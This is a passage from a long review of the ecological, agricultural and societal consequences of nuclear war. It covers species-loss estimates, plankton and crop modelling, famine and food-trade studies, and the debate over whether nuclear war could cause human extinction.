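### Where the comparison misleads

Some differences between the two events make a war look less dangerous than the table suggests. The Cretaceous world was warm and had little or no permanent ice. Species outside the tropics today descend from populations that lived through repeated ice ages, and many of them survive a winter every year.

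The damage also depends on the season. Bones of fish that died on the day of the impact show that it was spring in the Northern Hemisphere, when many animals were breeding and plants had begun to grow. If a war came in January, most northern trees would be dormant and hardened against frost, but the same cold in July would catch them in full leaf.

Other differences would make extinctions more likely. Human beings have already pushed many species close to extinction. About 1% of species have died out since about 1800, according to Kaiho, but conservationists consider about 28% of the species they have assessed to be threatened. A species confined to a few reserves might die out in cold that it would survive if it were spread across a continent. Farmland and cities would also block species from moving towards the equator. After the war, hungry people would hunt the remaining animals and clear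 forests to replace failed fields.

The 75% figure comes from species that left good fossils, mostly marine animals with shells. Most living species are insects and other small creatures of the tropical forests, which leave few fossils and many of which biologists have never named. A war could therefore wipe out a great many species without much changing the kind of fossil record that the 75% is based on.

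The kinds of animals that survived the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous are probably a better guide to the effects of a nuclear war than the total number of species lost. Nearly all land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms died out. Birds, small mammals, turtles and crocodiles survived, and animals in rivers and lakes lost a smaller share of their species than those on land. Many of the survivors could shelter in water or burrows, or could live on dead plants and the animals that eat them. Animals on the deep-sea floor, which feed on debris sinking from above, lost few species.

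### The Toba eruption

The eruption of Toba, a volcano on Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago is the nearest thing to a test of how today's species respond to a sudden loss of sunlight. It was the largest eruption in at least the past two million years and ejected at least about 2,800 cubic kilometres of magma. The fossil record shows no wave of extinctions afterwards.

How reassuring the Toba eruption is depends on how much it cooled the world, which nobody knows. Estimates of the sulphur it put into the stratosphere differ by more than a factor of ten, and simulated cooling ranges from a few degrees to more than 10°C. Sediment from Lake Malawi in East Africa shows no sign of marked cooling there. If the cooling was near the top of the range, Toba is good evidence that most species could survive a few years as cold as those after the 150 Tg war. If it was near the bottom, the eruption only helps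 to show that the smaller wars would not cause a mass extinction.

Volcanic particles also leave the air sooner than soot does, so the cold after Toba probably passed more quickly than a nuclear winter would. Toba erupted during a glacial period, when there were few people and wild species occupied most of their natural range.

### An estimate of species lost

Kunio Kaiho, a geologist at Tohoku University in Japan, made the only estimate cited here of how many species a nuclear war would wipe out. Kaiho related the soot and cooling from the asteroid to the share of animal species that disappeared, then compared them with soot from simulated wars. By this estimate, soot from a war between India and Pakistan would wipe out 10 to 20% of animal species, and soot from a war between the United States and Russia 40 to 50%, compared with 70% for the asteroid's soot.

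Kaiho defines a major mass extinction as the loss of more than 60% of species, so even the larger war would not cause one. The losses would still be on the scale of some lesser extinctions in the fossil record, such as the one at the end of the Jurassic.

These percentages look more precise than they are. Of the three soot loads, only the asteroid's comes from an actual extinction. Kaiho also assumed that life today is about as vulnerable as life in the distant past. Many of the ancient climate changes in the wider comparison lasted thousands of years or more, long enough to gradually kill off species that might have survived ten bad years.

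Kaiho also combined nuclear soot with global warming, pollution and deforestation by averaging the losses expected from each, with different weights in some versions. In the "most likely" case for the other three, a major war therefore brings the total loss to only 28 to 31%, less than the 40 to 50% that Kaiho gives for the soot alone, even though adding causes of extinction should not lower the total. The estimate is a useful sign that serious losses are conceivable at 150 Tg, but it is weak evidence for any particular number. The 10 to 20% for the smaller war seems especially doubtful, since it implies that a cooling of little more than 1°C for a few years would remove ten times as many species as two centuries of hunting, farming and industry.

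### Forests, grasslands and seeds

The National Academies committee distinguished between local extinction, in which a species disappears from one area and can return from another, and global extinction, which is permanent. Its ecologists thought local extinctions were possible after a nuclear war but considered the effects on biodiversity highly uncertain, and the committee gave no percentage.

They gave good reasons to expect many plants to return. Cold that kills leaves and stems often leaves seeds, roots and bulbs alive in the soil. In the drylands of New Mexico, a week in which temperatures fell to −31°C did not change the number or mix of plants. A photograph in the 1979 assessment on Atomic Archive shows a chestnut tree in Nagasaki that put out new leaves and shoots two months after the bomb. Animals have cold-resistant eggs and larvae, and larger animals can walk or fly back.

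A week is short, though, compared with the years the smoke would last. Seeds in the soil die off gradually, and plants that sprout in a false spring and then freeze leave no new seed. Nobody knows how many such years would use up the seeds in the soil. The committee therefore treated the length of the cold as at least as important as its severity.

Plant growth might even increase in some places. Water is the main limit on growth in grasslands and deserts, and cooler air draws less of it out of the soil. If evaporation fell more than rainfall did, the soil would hold more water. Measurements at 296 sites on the American Great Plains support this, since cooler sites produced more plant growth for the same rainfall. Northern forests would do worse, because cold already limits their growth and the frost-free season would shrink.

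People's response to the lost harvests could affect other species as much as the change in weather. If farmers abandoned fields in Canada or Russia, wild species might move in. But if people elsewhere then cleared tropical forest to grow the missing food, many more species would lose habitat than gain it. A large share of the extinctions caused by a war could therefore come from forest clearing in countries that the smoke had not made very cold.

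Ash and eroded soil would damage lakes and rivers near the targets. Mount St Helens released about 540 million tons of ash in 1980. The eruption permanently changed the courses of streams, but after about five years there was little lasting effect on the region's biodiversity. That recovery depended on plants and animals returning from undamaged land nearby, and a large war might leave much less of that land.

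### Plankton, fish and coral

Modellers have studied the sea more closely than the land. Toon's group simulated wars with 5 to 47 Tg of soot and found that the growth of phytoplankton, summed over the world's oceans, fell by 3 to 20%. With 27 Tg, growth fell by 25 to 50% in the northern Atlantic and Pacific, which are normally among the most productive seas. In the eastern Pacific near the equator, another study simulated these changes in the carbon that phytoplankton take up each year:

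| Soot | Carbon per square metre | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 245 g | |
| 27 Tg | 185 g | −24% |
| 47 Tg | 175 g | −29% |
| 150 Tg | 125 g | −49% |

Halving plankton growth would starve many animals higher up the food chain, but it would be much less severe than the collapse at the base that Sagan expected to last at least a year. Cold surface water would partly offset the loss by sinking and mixing with nutrient-rich deeper water. In Harrison's 150 Tg simulation, this raised surface nitrate by about 30%. In the Sargasso Sea, which is normally short of nutrients, plankton growth recovered within two years, and summer blooms were then stronger than usual for another five. In the subpolar North Atlantic, darkness outweighed the extra nutrients for up to six years.

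Fish would decline less than plankton. In a simulation published in 2020 by Kim Scherrer and colleagues, the total mass of fish in the sea fell by about 18% after the 150 Tg war, roughly the same drop that unchecked global warming would cause by 2100.

Corals build their skeletons from aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate that forms less easily when its saturation state in seawater falls. Cold water absorbs more carbon dioxide, which lowers the saturation state. Lovenduski's group found that it fell by an average of 0.1 with 27 Tg of soot, 0.2 with 47 Tg and 0.35 with 150 Tg, and had not recovered after 15 years. Around the reefs of the Caribbean and the western Pacific, it fell by about 0.5 with 47 Tg. The committee's warning that coral skeletons might dissolve seems too strong for healthy reefs, because tropical surface water usually has a saturation state between 3 and 4 and aragonite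 dissolves only below 1. Slower growth is more likely. Cold itself may be the greater danger, since most reef-building corals cannot live for long in water below about 18°C.

None of these simulations counted extinctions. Only one study, Harrison's, had looked at changes in the variety of ocean life, and its model contained a few types of plankton. Diatoms, which are relatively large, briefly outweighed the smaller kinds, which took over again once nutrients were no longer plentiful.

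The models may respond wrongly to a sudden chill because researchers built them to follow slow warming over a century and tuned them to the present ocean. Few can simulate changes in ultraviolet light and seawater chemistry together, and they rarely account for organisms adapting. The committee called for new models of abrupt cooling, which researchers could test against volcanic eruptions and rare cold spells.

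### Ultraviolet light and wild species

Sagan expected ultraviolet light to rise by 200 to 400% after a very large war, whereas natural changes in the ozone layer had probably exposed living things to swings of about 10%. Simulations of the 5 Tg war produced a rise of 30 to 80%, which is less than Sagan forecast but far outside the natural range.

The ozone hole over Antarctica offers a partial test. Scientists working at the edge of the Antarctic sea ice in 1990 found that phytoplankton under the hole grew 6 to 12% less than they otherwise would have. The hole has opened every spring for more than forty years, and no species is known to have died out because of it. But it lasts only a few months each year, over a region where the Sun is low.

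Different stresses would also harm different species. Laboratory studies suggest that ultraviolet light would do more harm to phytoplankton without chalky shells, which seem to protect the species that have them. The change in seawater chemistry would harm the shelled species. After a 150 Tg war, the rise in ultraviolet light would be delayed until populations were only starting to recover.

*Additional Potential Effects of Nuclear War on Ecological Systems* (Hutchinson, Harwell and colleagues, 1985) gave the lack of comparable experiments as one reason why biologists could not predict such responses. Forty years later, the committee had much better climate models but hardly any more experiments on combined stresses.

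### From wild species to farms

More than 200 scientists from over 30 countries worked on the SCOPE study, whose second volume includes Hutchinson's chapter. They thought that most damaged ecosystems would regrow from spores, seeds, seedlings and stumps. Some would recover very slowly, and some would probably never return to their former state. Tropical forests were the worst case, because frost could kill trees over huge areas and the dead wood might burn for several years, putting more smoke into the air.

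Ehrlich's group had covered wild species at length in its forecast. SCOPE's biologists focused instead on the human population and studied damage to nature for its effects on people. This was partly a choice about what mattered most, but it also followed from their findings. A wild meadow can regrow from seed after a lost summer, but a wheat field that freezes before harvest yields no food that year. Crops could fail after a cooling of a few degrees that most forests would survive, so the dispute over whether July would bring hard frost or only autumn weather mattered much less for farming than for wild species.

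People could not live on wild plants and animals either. SCOPE's scientists concluded that even undamaged ecosystems could not feed most of the people alive, and that mass starvation would probably kill more people than blast, heat or radiation.

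## Famine and the collapse of societies

A nuclear war between northern powers would burn hardly anyone in Nigeria or Indonesia, but it could starve people there. The world keeps little food in reserve, about three-quarters of a year's consumption by one estimate cited in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, and all of them except Brazil have nuclear weapons.

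Grain is so sensitive to modest cooling because a cereal plant needs a certain amount of warmth over the season to ripen. In a cool year it ripens late, and frost may kill it first. A few degrees of cooling can therefore destroy nearly the whole crop in Saskatchewan, but may have little effect on crops in southern India.

### From weather to calories

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University, Robock, Toon and their colleagues published the famine estimate on which most later work builds. They started from simulations of six wars: five between India and Pakistan, with 5 to 47 Tg of soot, and the standard war with 150 Tg. They fed the temperature, rainfall and sunlight from each into a model of maize, rice, soya beans and spring wheat, in which farmers kept growing the same crops in the same fields. They used another model to calculate the marine fish catch. The four crops and fish supply almost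 half the calories people eat. The group assumed that all other crops would lose the same share as the four modelled, and that meat, milk and eggs would decline with the supply of grass and feed.

It then worked out what each country would have to eat if all international food trade stopped:

calories without trade = calories with trade × (home production ÷ home supply)

A country's home supply is what it grows plus what it imports, minus what it exports. If trade stopped, a country that grows 60% of the wheat it uses would have 60% of its usual wheat calories, while an exporter that grows three times what it uses would have three times its usual supply.

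The group assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, and asked how many each country could feed in the second. It set the minimum at 1,911 kilocalories a day, on which an underweight population could survive and still work. If a country had only *c* kilocalories per person, the group gave the minimum to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest:

share of people without food = 1 − *c* ÷ 1,911

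The table gives the results if people eat half of the grain that now goes to animals.

| Soot (Tg) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
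| 47 | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops produced 7% fewer calories on average over the first five years. The loss reached 50% with 47 Tg, and about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. After a war that produced 150 Tg, the United States, Russia and China would each have about 1% of their normal calories, and India about 35%. Australia was the main exception because its simulated wheat grew about as well as before the war, or better.

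### What "could die" means

Xia's group wrote that more than 2 billion people could die from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The first figure comes from the scenarios with 37 and 47 Tg of soot. The 5 Tg scenario, which most people associate with India and Pakistan, leaves about an eighth as many without food. Xu and colleagues worded the result more carefully, giving a range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people who "could lack sufficient food".

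The famine death estimates are calculated from the calories available, and they assume a rule for sharing food that no government would follow. A country with 1,000 kilocalories per person a day would feed about half its people properly and let the other half starve. Sharing the same food equally might kill nearly everyone, though more slowly, so the rule gives the lowest possible death count for the food available. Other assumptions raise the count. The model does not allow for people planting hardier crops or eating new foods, and it includes people killed by the bombs among those who need feeding. It uses the population of 2010, when there were fewer people to feed but also smaller harvests.

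The group used only one crop model, and ran only one climate simulation for each war that produced more than 5 Tg of soot. For the 5 Tg war, six other crop models gave a somewhat larger average loss, which is some evidence that the chosen model does not exaggerate losses.

### What trade decides

Food trade matters most in the smaller wars. Xia's group calculated that if all trade stopped in a year with no war or cooling, countries could feed only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving about 350 million without food. The 5 Tg case leaves fewer people without food, 255 million, because people eat grain meant for animals, which gives the world about 13% more food calories than it had in 2010. Those 255 million would starve mainly because they live in importing countries, and the cooling contributes rather little.

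Cooling of this size would still be a serious shock. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, found in records from 1961 to 2023 that the typical country's crop production fell by about 30% in its worst year, but that global production rarely fell by more than 5%. A 7% global loss for five years running would be unprecedented in those records.

In the middle cases, sharing food makes the difference between mass death and survival. According to Xia's group, the world would still produce enough for everyone to survive after the 27 Tg war if countries shared it evenly and households wasted nothing. Even after the 47 Tg war, there would be enough if people also ate all the feed grain. Without trade, as the table assumes, 2.5 billion people would have no food after the 47 Tg war.

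In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt to estimate how much food trade would survive. They took the yields from Xia's study and reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lost between half and all of their food imports. Canada, Russia and the United States had little wheat left to sell, so Australia was the only major exporter. Most countries lost only 30 to 50% of their rice imports, because India, the leading exporter, stayed fairly warm. With 150 Tg, imports of every crop nearly stopped for most countries.

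Jehn and colleagues' method probably understates the loss of trade. Suppose a country harvests 100 million tons of wheat and exports 20 million. If the harvest falls by 30%, the model has it exporting 14 million tons and keeping 56 million for its own people, down from 80 million. A government would be more likely to stop exports. Jehn and colleagues did not model export bans and describe their result as the minimum change to expect. They also left out measures that would help, such as sowing winter wheat, which tolerates cold better than spring wheat.

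Governments have stopped exports over much smaller disruptions. In the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, one exporter after another restricted sales to protect its own consumers, and the price roughly tripled although there had been no major harvest failure. India banned exports of ordinary white rice in 2023 because of a poor monsoon and rising prices at home. Assuming that trade would stop entirely is extreme, but for the larger wars it seems more realistic than assuming that trade would continue as usual.

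### What the estimate leaves out

Modern harvests also depend on factories. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to the same four crops if the world lost its electricity and could no longer make fertiliser, pesticide or fuel. They fitted a statistical model to maps of today's yields and of farmers' use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then ran it with those inputs cut. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, when farmers would still have stocks to ration, and by 35 to 48% after that. Yields in parts of Europe and the Americas could fall by 75%. Most African countries would lose much less, because their farmers use little fertiliser.

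This study did not include cooling, so its losses would come on top of those from the cold, though the two do not simply add up. A field that loses 90% of its crop to cold and then 40% of the remainder has lost 94% in total. In countries that stay warm, the loss of fertiliser could reduce harvests more than the cooling does.

It is less certain whether a war would cut off fertiliser worldwide. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids, and a single explosion could affect the whole contiguous United States. Large transformers take 12 to 24 months to replace. Countries that took no part in the war might keep their power but lose suppliers. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) argues that a war between major powers could bring down industry around the world by breaking supply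 chains.

Ultraviolet light seems to matter less. A 2025 study by Shi and others, which Jehn's review summarises, found that it would reduce yields further only in the most severe wars. In those wars the extra ultraviolet light would arrive only after the darkness, so it would mostly slow the recovery of farming.

A more basic problem is that modellers built the crop models for present or warmer climates, and nobody has calibrated them for the dim light of a nuclear winter. The models could overstate or understate the losses. Leaves in full sun cannot use all the light they receive, so a crop might lose proportionally less growth than light. But cold and dimness together might stop grain from forming at all. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies emergency food supplies, are growing crops in cold, dim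 chambers. Until they and others have results, the 90% loss is a calculation far outside the range in which anyone has tested the model.

### Moving crops and making new foods

Xia's group assumed that every crop would still be grown where it is now. Simon Blouin and colleagues at ALLFED concluded in 2025 that relocating crops could make up a substantial part of the lost harvest. Farmers in warm countries would plant hardy crops such as wheat and potatoes, which now do best further north. These crops could probably grow there, but it would be difficult to get seed to another continent within months while hungry people were eating the grain needed for seed.

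Other foods need little or no sunlight. Bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen can produce protein in steel tanks. Converted paper mills could break wood down into sugar. Simple greenhouses could keep crops growing in the tropics. Seaweed looks especially promising because it grows fast in warm seas and could benefit from the nutrients that cooling stirs up from below. In a 2024 simulation by Jehn and others, seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand, though much of that would have to go to animals and fuel because people can eat only limited amounts of seaweed.

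Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, combined these measures for the 150 Tg war, the same scenario as the estimate of 5 billion deaths. They ran simulations with and without food trade, using a linear optimisation model, which searches for the best possible use of limited resources. They concluded that new foods and continued trade together could potentially feed everyone.

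The two studies differ mostly over what people would do. At 150 Tg, trade alone would save comparatively few. The world would have less than a quarter of its normal calories, and dividing them into equal minimum rations would keep perhaps 2 billion people alive, instead of the 1.4 billion in Xia's calculation. Everyone else would depend on the new foods and on trade in them, since seaweed from Indonesia would have to be shipped to countries such as Poland.

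An optimisation model assumes that every decision is correct and on time. Real governments would have to start rationing grain within weeks, slaughter most farm animals before they ate the reserves, and build new industries during the worst crisis in history. Stocks would last only about nine months at normal rates of eating, which is as long as the shortest estimate of the time needed to scale up seaweed production. People in poor countries might not be able to buy the new foods even if factories made them. Rivers and colleagues have shown that mass starvation after the largest war is not physically inevitable, but their result gives little indication of how likely people would be to avoid it.

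Jehn acknowledges in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that no research explores what makes famine or its prevention more likely. In *Resilience Reconsidered*, Chan, Dal Prá and colleagues (2025) call for models of food distribution and trade relations after a war. ALLFED's researchers wrote most of the studies of emergency foods, and the organisation exists to promote such preparations, so independent checks would be valuable here too.

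The United States might manage without trade. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether it could feed itself if no crops, wild plants or fish were available anywhere, a case its author considers unlikely. The country's large food stocks would give it time to develop other sources, and its varied industry might keep running without imports. In a nuclear war with Russia, however, its factories and grain terminals would be among the likely targets.

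### New Zealand: food without fuel or medicine

New Zealand could have plenty to eat after a nuclear war and still lose much of what makes it a modern society. It has about 5 million people and lies far from any likely target, and the surrounding ocean would soften the cold. It exports about 95% of its milk. If the cold cut milk production by 80%, the remainder would still be four times what New Zealanders now consume.

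Moving milk from farms to towns takes diesel, though, and New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022. It imports all its refined fuel and keeps only a few weeks' supply of diesel in the country. Farms use a small part of the total, so strict rationing could make the stock last longer, and farmers could grow rapeseed for biodiesel if the country built enough processing plants. Most of the electricity comes from dams and other renewable sources, which need imported spare parts but no imported fuel.

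Medicines would be harder to replace because New Zealand imports nearly all of them. Insulin has to stay cold and does not keep for much more than two years, and a person with type 1 diabetes dies within days or weeks without it. Hospitals would also run out of antibiotics and anaesthetics. Jehn's review cites separate studies of New Zealand's food, fuel and medicines. The food supply could hold up with frost-resistant crops, but fuel and medicines depend on trade.

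Xia's group expected refugees to head for New Zealand and Australia. Surplus food would help both countries cope with the arrivals, and a government that could still feed its people would probably stay in control. New Zealand would be much poorer and people would die of conditions that are now treatable, but none of this amounts to the collapse of the state.

### Whether famine would bring collapse

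Severe famines have happened without a collapse of civilisation, meaning a worldwide and lasting breakdown of states, industry and food supply. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, but the government that had caused it stayed in power. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within a few years, and kingdoms, courts and markets carried on. But the plague left the fields and many of the animals, so survivors had more land and food each than before. Survivors of the first years of a nuclear winter would have less, so the comparison with the Black Death is too optimistic.

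Volcanic eruptions are the closest historical parallel to nuclear winter. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, the world cooled by about half a degree. Harvests failed in Europe and New England, where farmers sold animals they could not feed. There were famines and riots, but no major state fell. The eruption of Huaynaputina in Peru in 1600 probably caused Russia's failed harvests of 1601 to 1603, and by some estimates a third of the population died. The ruling dynasty fell, and civil war and foreign invasion followed until a new dynasty took over in 1613. Famine can therefore bring down a state, but the state can recover within about a decade.

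These cases are a guide only to the smallest wars. Even the 5 Tg war would cool the world two or three times as much as Tambora did, and for longer. Russians in 1601 mostly grew their own food, whereas most people today live in cities and rely on interdependent systems. There are two quite different views of what that implies.

On the pessimistic view, a failure in one system would bring down the others. Nick Ritchie of the University of York makes this case in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper published in October 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. He argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance are closely linked and built for efficiency rather than resilience, so even a "limited" nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices, cut off water and power, and overwhelm governments far from the war when people most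 needed them.

Several studies in Jehn's review describe what such links might look like:

- Water: utilities bury pipes below the depth at which the ground normally freezes. A 2026 study found that deeper frost would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere.
- Power: long blackouts are likely in the countries at war, and output from renewable sources would fall elsewhere.
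- Ports: sea ice could close several important ones after a large war. This is an inference from putting a map of ports beside a map of simulated ice.
- Finance: losses could spread through the financial system and reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

These links are plausible, but the evidence for a worldwide chain reaction is thin. Losses of hundreds of billions of dollars would be less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, and the financial system survived larger losses in 2008. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) reviewed research on the economic effects of nuclear war going back to the 1950s and called for an urgent reassessment because so much of the economy has changed since. The National Academies committee called it a paradox that the need for policy is greatest where the uncertainty is greatest. Ritchie's argument shows how a small war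 could become a global crisis, but not how often it would.

Optimists point out that people respond to shortages. Between 1939 and 1942, Britain lost about half its food imports to submarines and a shipping shortage. The government ploughed up grassland, rationed food and kept its people fed, and many of the poor ate better than before the war. Britain had normal sunshine and American help, but its experience shows how quickly a functioning state can change what a country grows and eats. Another study in Jehn's review suggests that water utilities could also protect their pipes with enough preparation.

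Links between systems also help, because a country whose harvest fails can survive by trading with one whose harvest did not. Jehn and colleagues describe the food trade as able to absorb small shocks but vulnerable to large ones. They cite historical research in which societies survived several crises at once when they had sound infrastructure, could act on a large scale and had strong social cohesion. They also cite the end of the Late Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, when trade networks around the eastern Mediterranean broke down and several states collapsed.

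Which view is more convincing depends largely on the soot load. After a 5 Tg war the world would still have enough food, and a global collapse would require an unusually long series of bad decisions about exports. India and Pakistan might collapse as states, and some poor importing countries might follow. Between about 16 and 47 Tg, the outcome depends on whether the remaining exporters keep selling. If they do not, a third of humanity could starve, and governments seem unlikely to survive in the northern countries that lost most of their harvests.

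In a 150 Tg war, the United States, Russia, China and most of Europe would be bombed and then have almost no harvest for several years. No modern state has lost three-quarters of its people in two years, and there is no good reason to think one could keep functioning if it did. Civilisation would collapse across most of the Northern Hemisphere unless emergency foods arrived on an unprecedented scale.

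Society might not collapse everywhere. India would still have food for hundreds of millions of people, and Australia would probably have a surplus. Xia estimates that about 1.4 billion people would still have enough to eat after two years, roughly the world's population in the late nineteenth century. The world then had governments, railways and a global grain trade, but it also had coal mines, draught horses and millions of people who knew how to farm without diesel.

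## The argument from nuclear war to human extinction

Anyone who argues that nuclear war could end the human species has to explain how the 1.4 billion people who still have food after the worst famine would die too. The full argument has six premises:

1. The nuclear powers fight a large war.
2. The warheads set a great many cities on fire.
3. The fires put a high soot load, somewhere near 150 Tg, into the upper atmosphere.
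4. Severe cold, darkness and ozone loss reach every inhabited region.
5. No group of survivors can feed itself through the worst years.
6. Some groups do get through, but all of them die out later.

The first four premises must all be true. After that, extinction needs only one of the last two.

### Schell's case

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) based his case on ozone loss and on how little anyone knew about the Earth. His argument did not depend on soot, and he expected dust and smoke together to cool the Earth by only about half a degree Celsius.

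For some three billion years life stayed in the sea, where water gave it some protection from ultraviolet light. It moved onto land at about the time the ozone layer became thick enough to shield it. Schell therefore asked whether losing much of the ozone might drive life, including human life, off the land again. He relied on the 1975 estimate of ozone loss, which assumed outdated large warheads. Michael McElroy, an atmospheric physicist at Harvard, told him that newer chemistry would probably not change the figure much, and McElroy was about right for warheads of that size.

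The argument from ignorance has held up better. Harmful fallout surprised scientists in 1954, as did the electromagnetic pulse later and the threat to the ozone layer in the 1970s. Schell saw no reason to think the surprises were over. No one could settle the question by experiment, because there is only one Earth and the experimenters live on it. He compared scientists to someone who has to work out all of medicine by observing one person.

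He concluded that "a full-scale nuclear holocaust could lead to the extinction of mankind", but listed reasons it might be unlikely. The two sides might hold weapons back, for instance, or the ecosphere might withstand the shock. Because of such unknowns, no one can rule out extinction or tell whether its chance is one in three or one in a million.

### Sagan and the biologists

A year later the TTAPS study supplied a mechanism by which nuclear war might affect the whole world. Sagan wrote that sunlight would heat the smoke and change the winds, carrying fine particles across the equator within weeks and bringing cold and darkness to the Southern Hemisphere. Some war scenarios also had more than 100 megatons falling on equatorial and southern targets, which would send particles into the air there as well.

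Sagan then described how one hardship might worsen another. The ground would freeze to a depth of about a metre, leaving many people without fresh water, and burning plastics would fill the air with poisonous gases. Radiation, and later ultraviolet light, would weaken people's immune systems while disease-carrying insects multiplied. He thought epidemics might then spread across the world with no medical care to stop them.

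Ehrlich's group of biologists thought that eventually there "might be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere". They said only that they could not exclude the extinction of the whole species. Sagan was a little bolder and wrote that the death of every person on Earth "now seems possible", but added that nobody could know that the worst would happen.

The argument's weak point is the step from effects in one hemisphere to effects in both. Sagan himself named Argentina, Australia and South Africa as places where farming might continue if the climate there changed little. The TTAPS model could not show how much it would change, because it simulated a single column of air and so could not represent differences between hemispheres.

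Sagan also observed that the effects scientists had overlooked almost always made nuclear war look worse. This is partly because assessments count a harmful effect as zero until someone discovers it, so the discovery can only raise the total. Later corrections have gone both ways. Estimates of ozone loss from fireballs fell as warheads got smaller, ozone loss from smoke turned out larger than expected, and the 100-megaton threshold disappeared.

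### Martin's objections

The most thorough early criticism came from inside the peace movement. In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) estimated that a major war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, and that hunger and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. That would leave about 4 billion people alive, roughly nine-tenths of the world's population at the time.

Martin looked for scientific arguments that nuclear war could kill everyone and found only two of any substance. In 1969 Ernest Sternglass suggested that strontium-90 might cause enough genetic damage to end the species, but almost no other scientists supported the idea. In 1976 Bernard Feld claimed that enough fission could give everyone in the world a lethal dose of radiation. By Martin's account, that would take at least ten times the existing stockpiles, and the fallout would still be uneven enough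 for many people to survive.

He also argued against the popular idea of "overkill", that the superpowers could kill everyone several times over, because it assumes that deaths rise in proportion to explosive power. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly ten people per ton of explosive power. Applying that rate to 6,500 megatons gives 65 billion deaths, more than twelve times the world's population in 1982. But a bomb a thousand times as powerful would not have killed 130 million people in Hiroshima, because only about 250,000 people were there.

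Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, thought most of the reviewers he read had it nearly backwards when they praised Schell's account of the effects of nuclear war and dismissed his politics. He credited Schell with the first carefully argued case for extinction, but objected that Schell repeatedly chose the worst estimate and then treated it as settled. To show that fallout could kill almost all Americans, for example, Schell assumed that 10,000 megatons would be spread evenly over the United States and that every bomb would explode at ground level. The Soviet Union had perhaps 7,500 megatons, and Martin doubted that even half of it could reach the United States. Any warhead used there could not also be used against Europe, China or Japan.

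Martin knew of Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke and accepted that it might ruin a season's crops in the north. But nobody had yet calculated how much the smoke would cool the climate, and he expected most of the later deaths to occur in the countries under attack. The famine studies have since overturned that expectation. After a 150 Tg war, the share of people still alive would be nearer a fifth than the nine-tenths his estimate implied. This error affects his death toll far more than his conclusion, because a fifth of humanity is still more than a billion people.

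In 1984, after the nuclear winter studies had appeared, Martin made his case again in "Extinction politics". Pittock (1984), who would soon lead the SCOPE volume on the atmosphere, replied that such phrases were disrespectful and lumped together sincere people's very different claims. He had a point, since Lord Mountbatten had declared in 1979 that a nuclear war would leave no survivors, whereas Schell and the biologists had claimed only that extinction was possible.

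### The war and the smoke

*Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites estimates that the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war is 1% a year, or between 0.3 and 3%. At a constant 1% a year, the chance over a century would be 63%. It would be 26% at 0.3% a year and 95% at 3%.

The historical record counts against the top of that range. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk had been 3% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been only about 10%, compared with 46% at 1% a year.

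Premise 1 also requires the war to be large. Sagan reported that most military planners thought a "small" nuclear war almost impossible to contain. Martin answered that limited wars were a real possibility and that the peace movement had neglected them because it thought only about the worst case. No war between nuclear powers has ever begun with a few warheads, so there is no evidence to show which view is right.

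The best support for premises 2 and 3 is that many military targets are in cities. However, a large but plausible war would probably produce at most a few tens of teragrams of soot.

That could change if arsenals grew again. A commenter on the forum post *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* pointed out that the United States now spends about a thirtieth of its national income on its armed forces, down from about a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s. The world could therefore afford far more warheads than it had at the Cold War peak. Luke Oman, who worked on the 2007 simulations with Robock, expects the damage to grow more slowly than the number of warheads, because the number of cities that could burn is limited.

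### Whether the cold would reach everyone

Simulations support premise 4 in the sense that 150 Tg of soot would make the whole world colder and darker and destroy much of the ozone everywhere. But premise 5 requires every region to become too cold, dark or dry to support anyone, and in the same simulations Australian wheat grew about as well as before the war. Ozone loss does not establish premise 5 either, because people can cover up and work at dusk.

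In one of the few numerical estimates by a climate scientist, Oman put the chance that the 150 Tg war would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned from the Toba eruption, which people survived and which he thought might have caused comparable cooling. He thought human survival would depend on conditions in the Southern Hemisphere, and he gave only a 1 to 5% chance that these would be materially worse than after Toba. He acknowledged that Toba is an uncertain guide. Some researchers think the human population shrank drastically around that time. If it did, and if the eruption cooled the world less than Oman assumed, people are more vulnerable to cold than his estimate implies.

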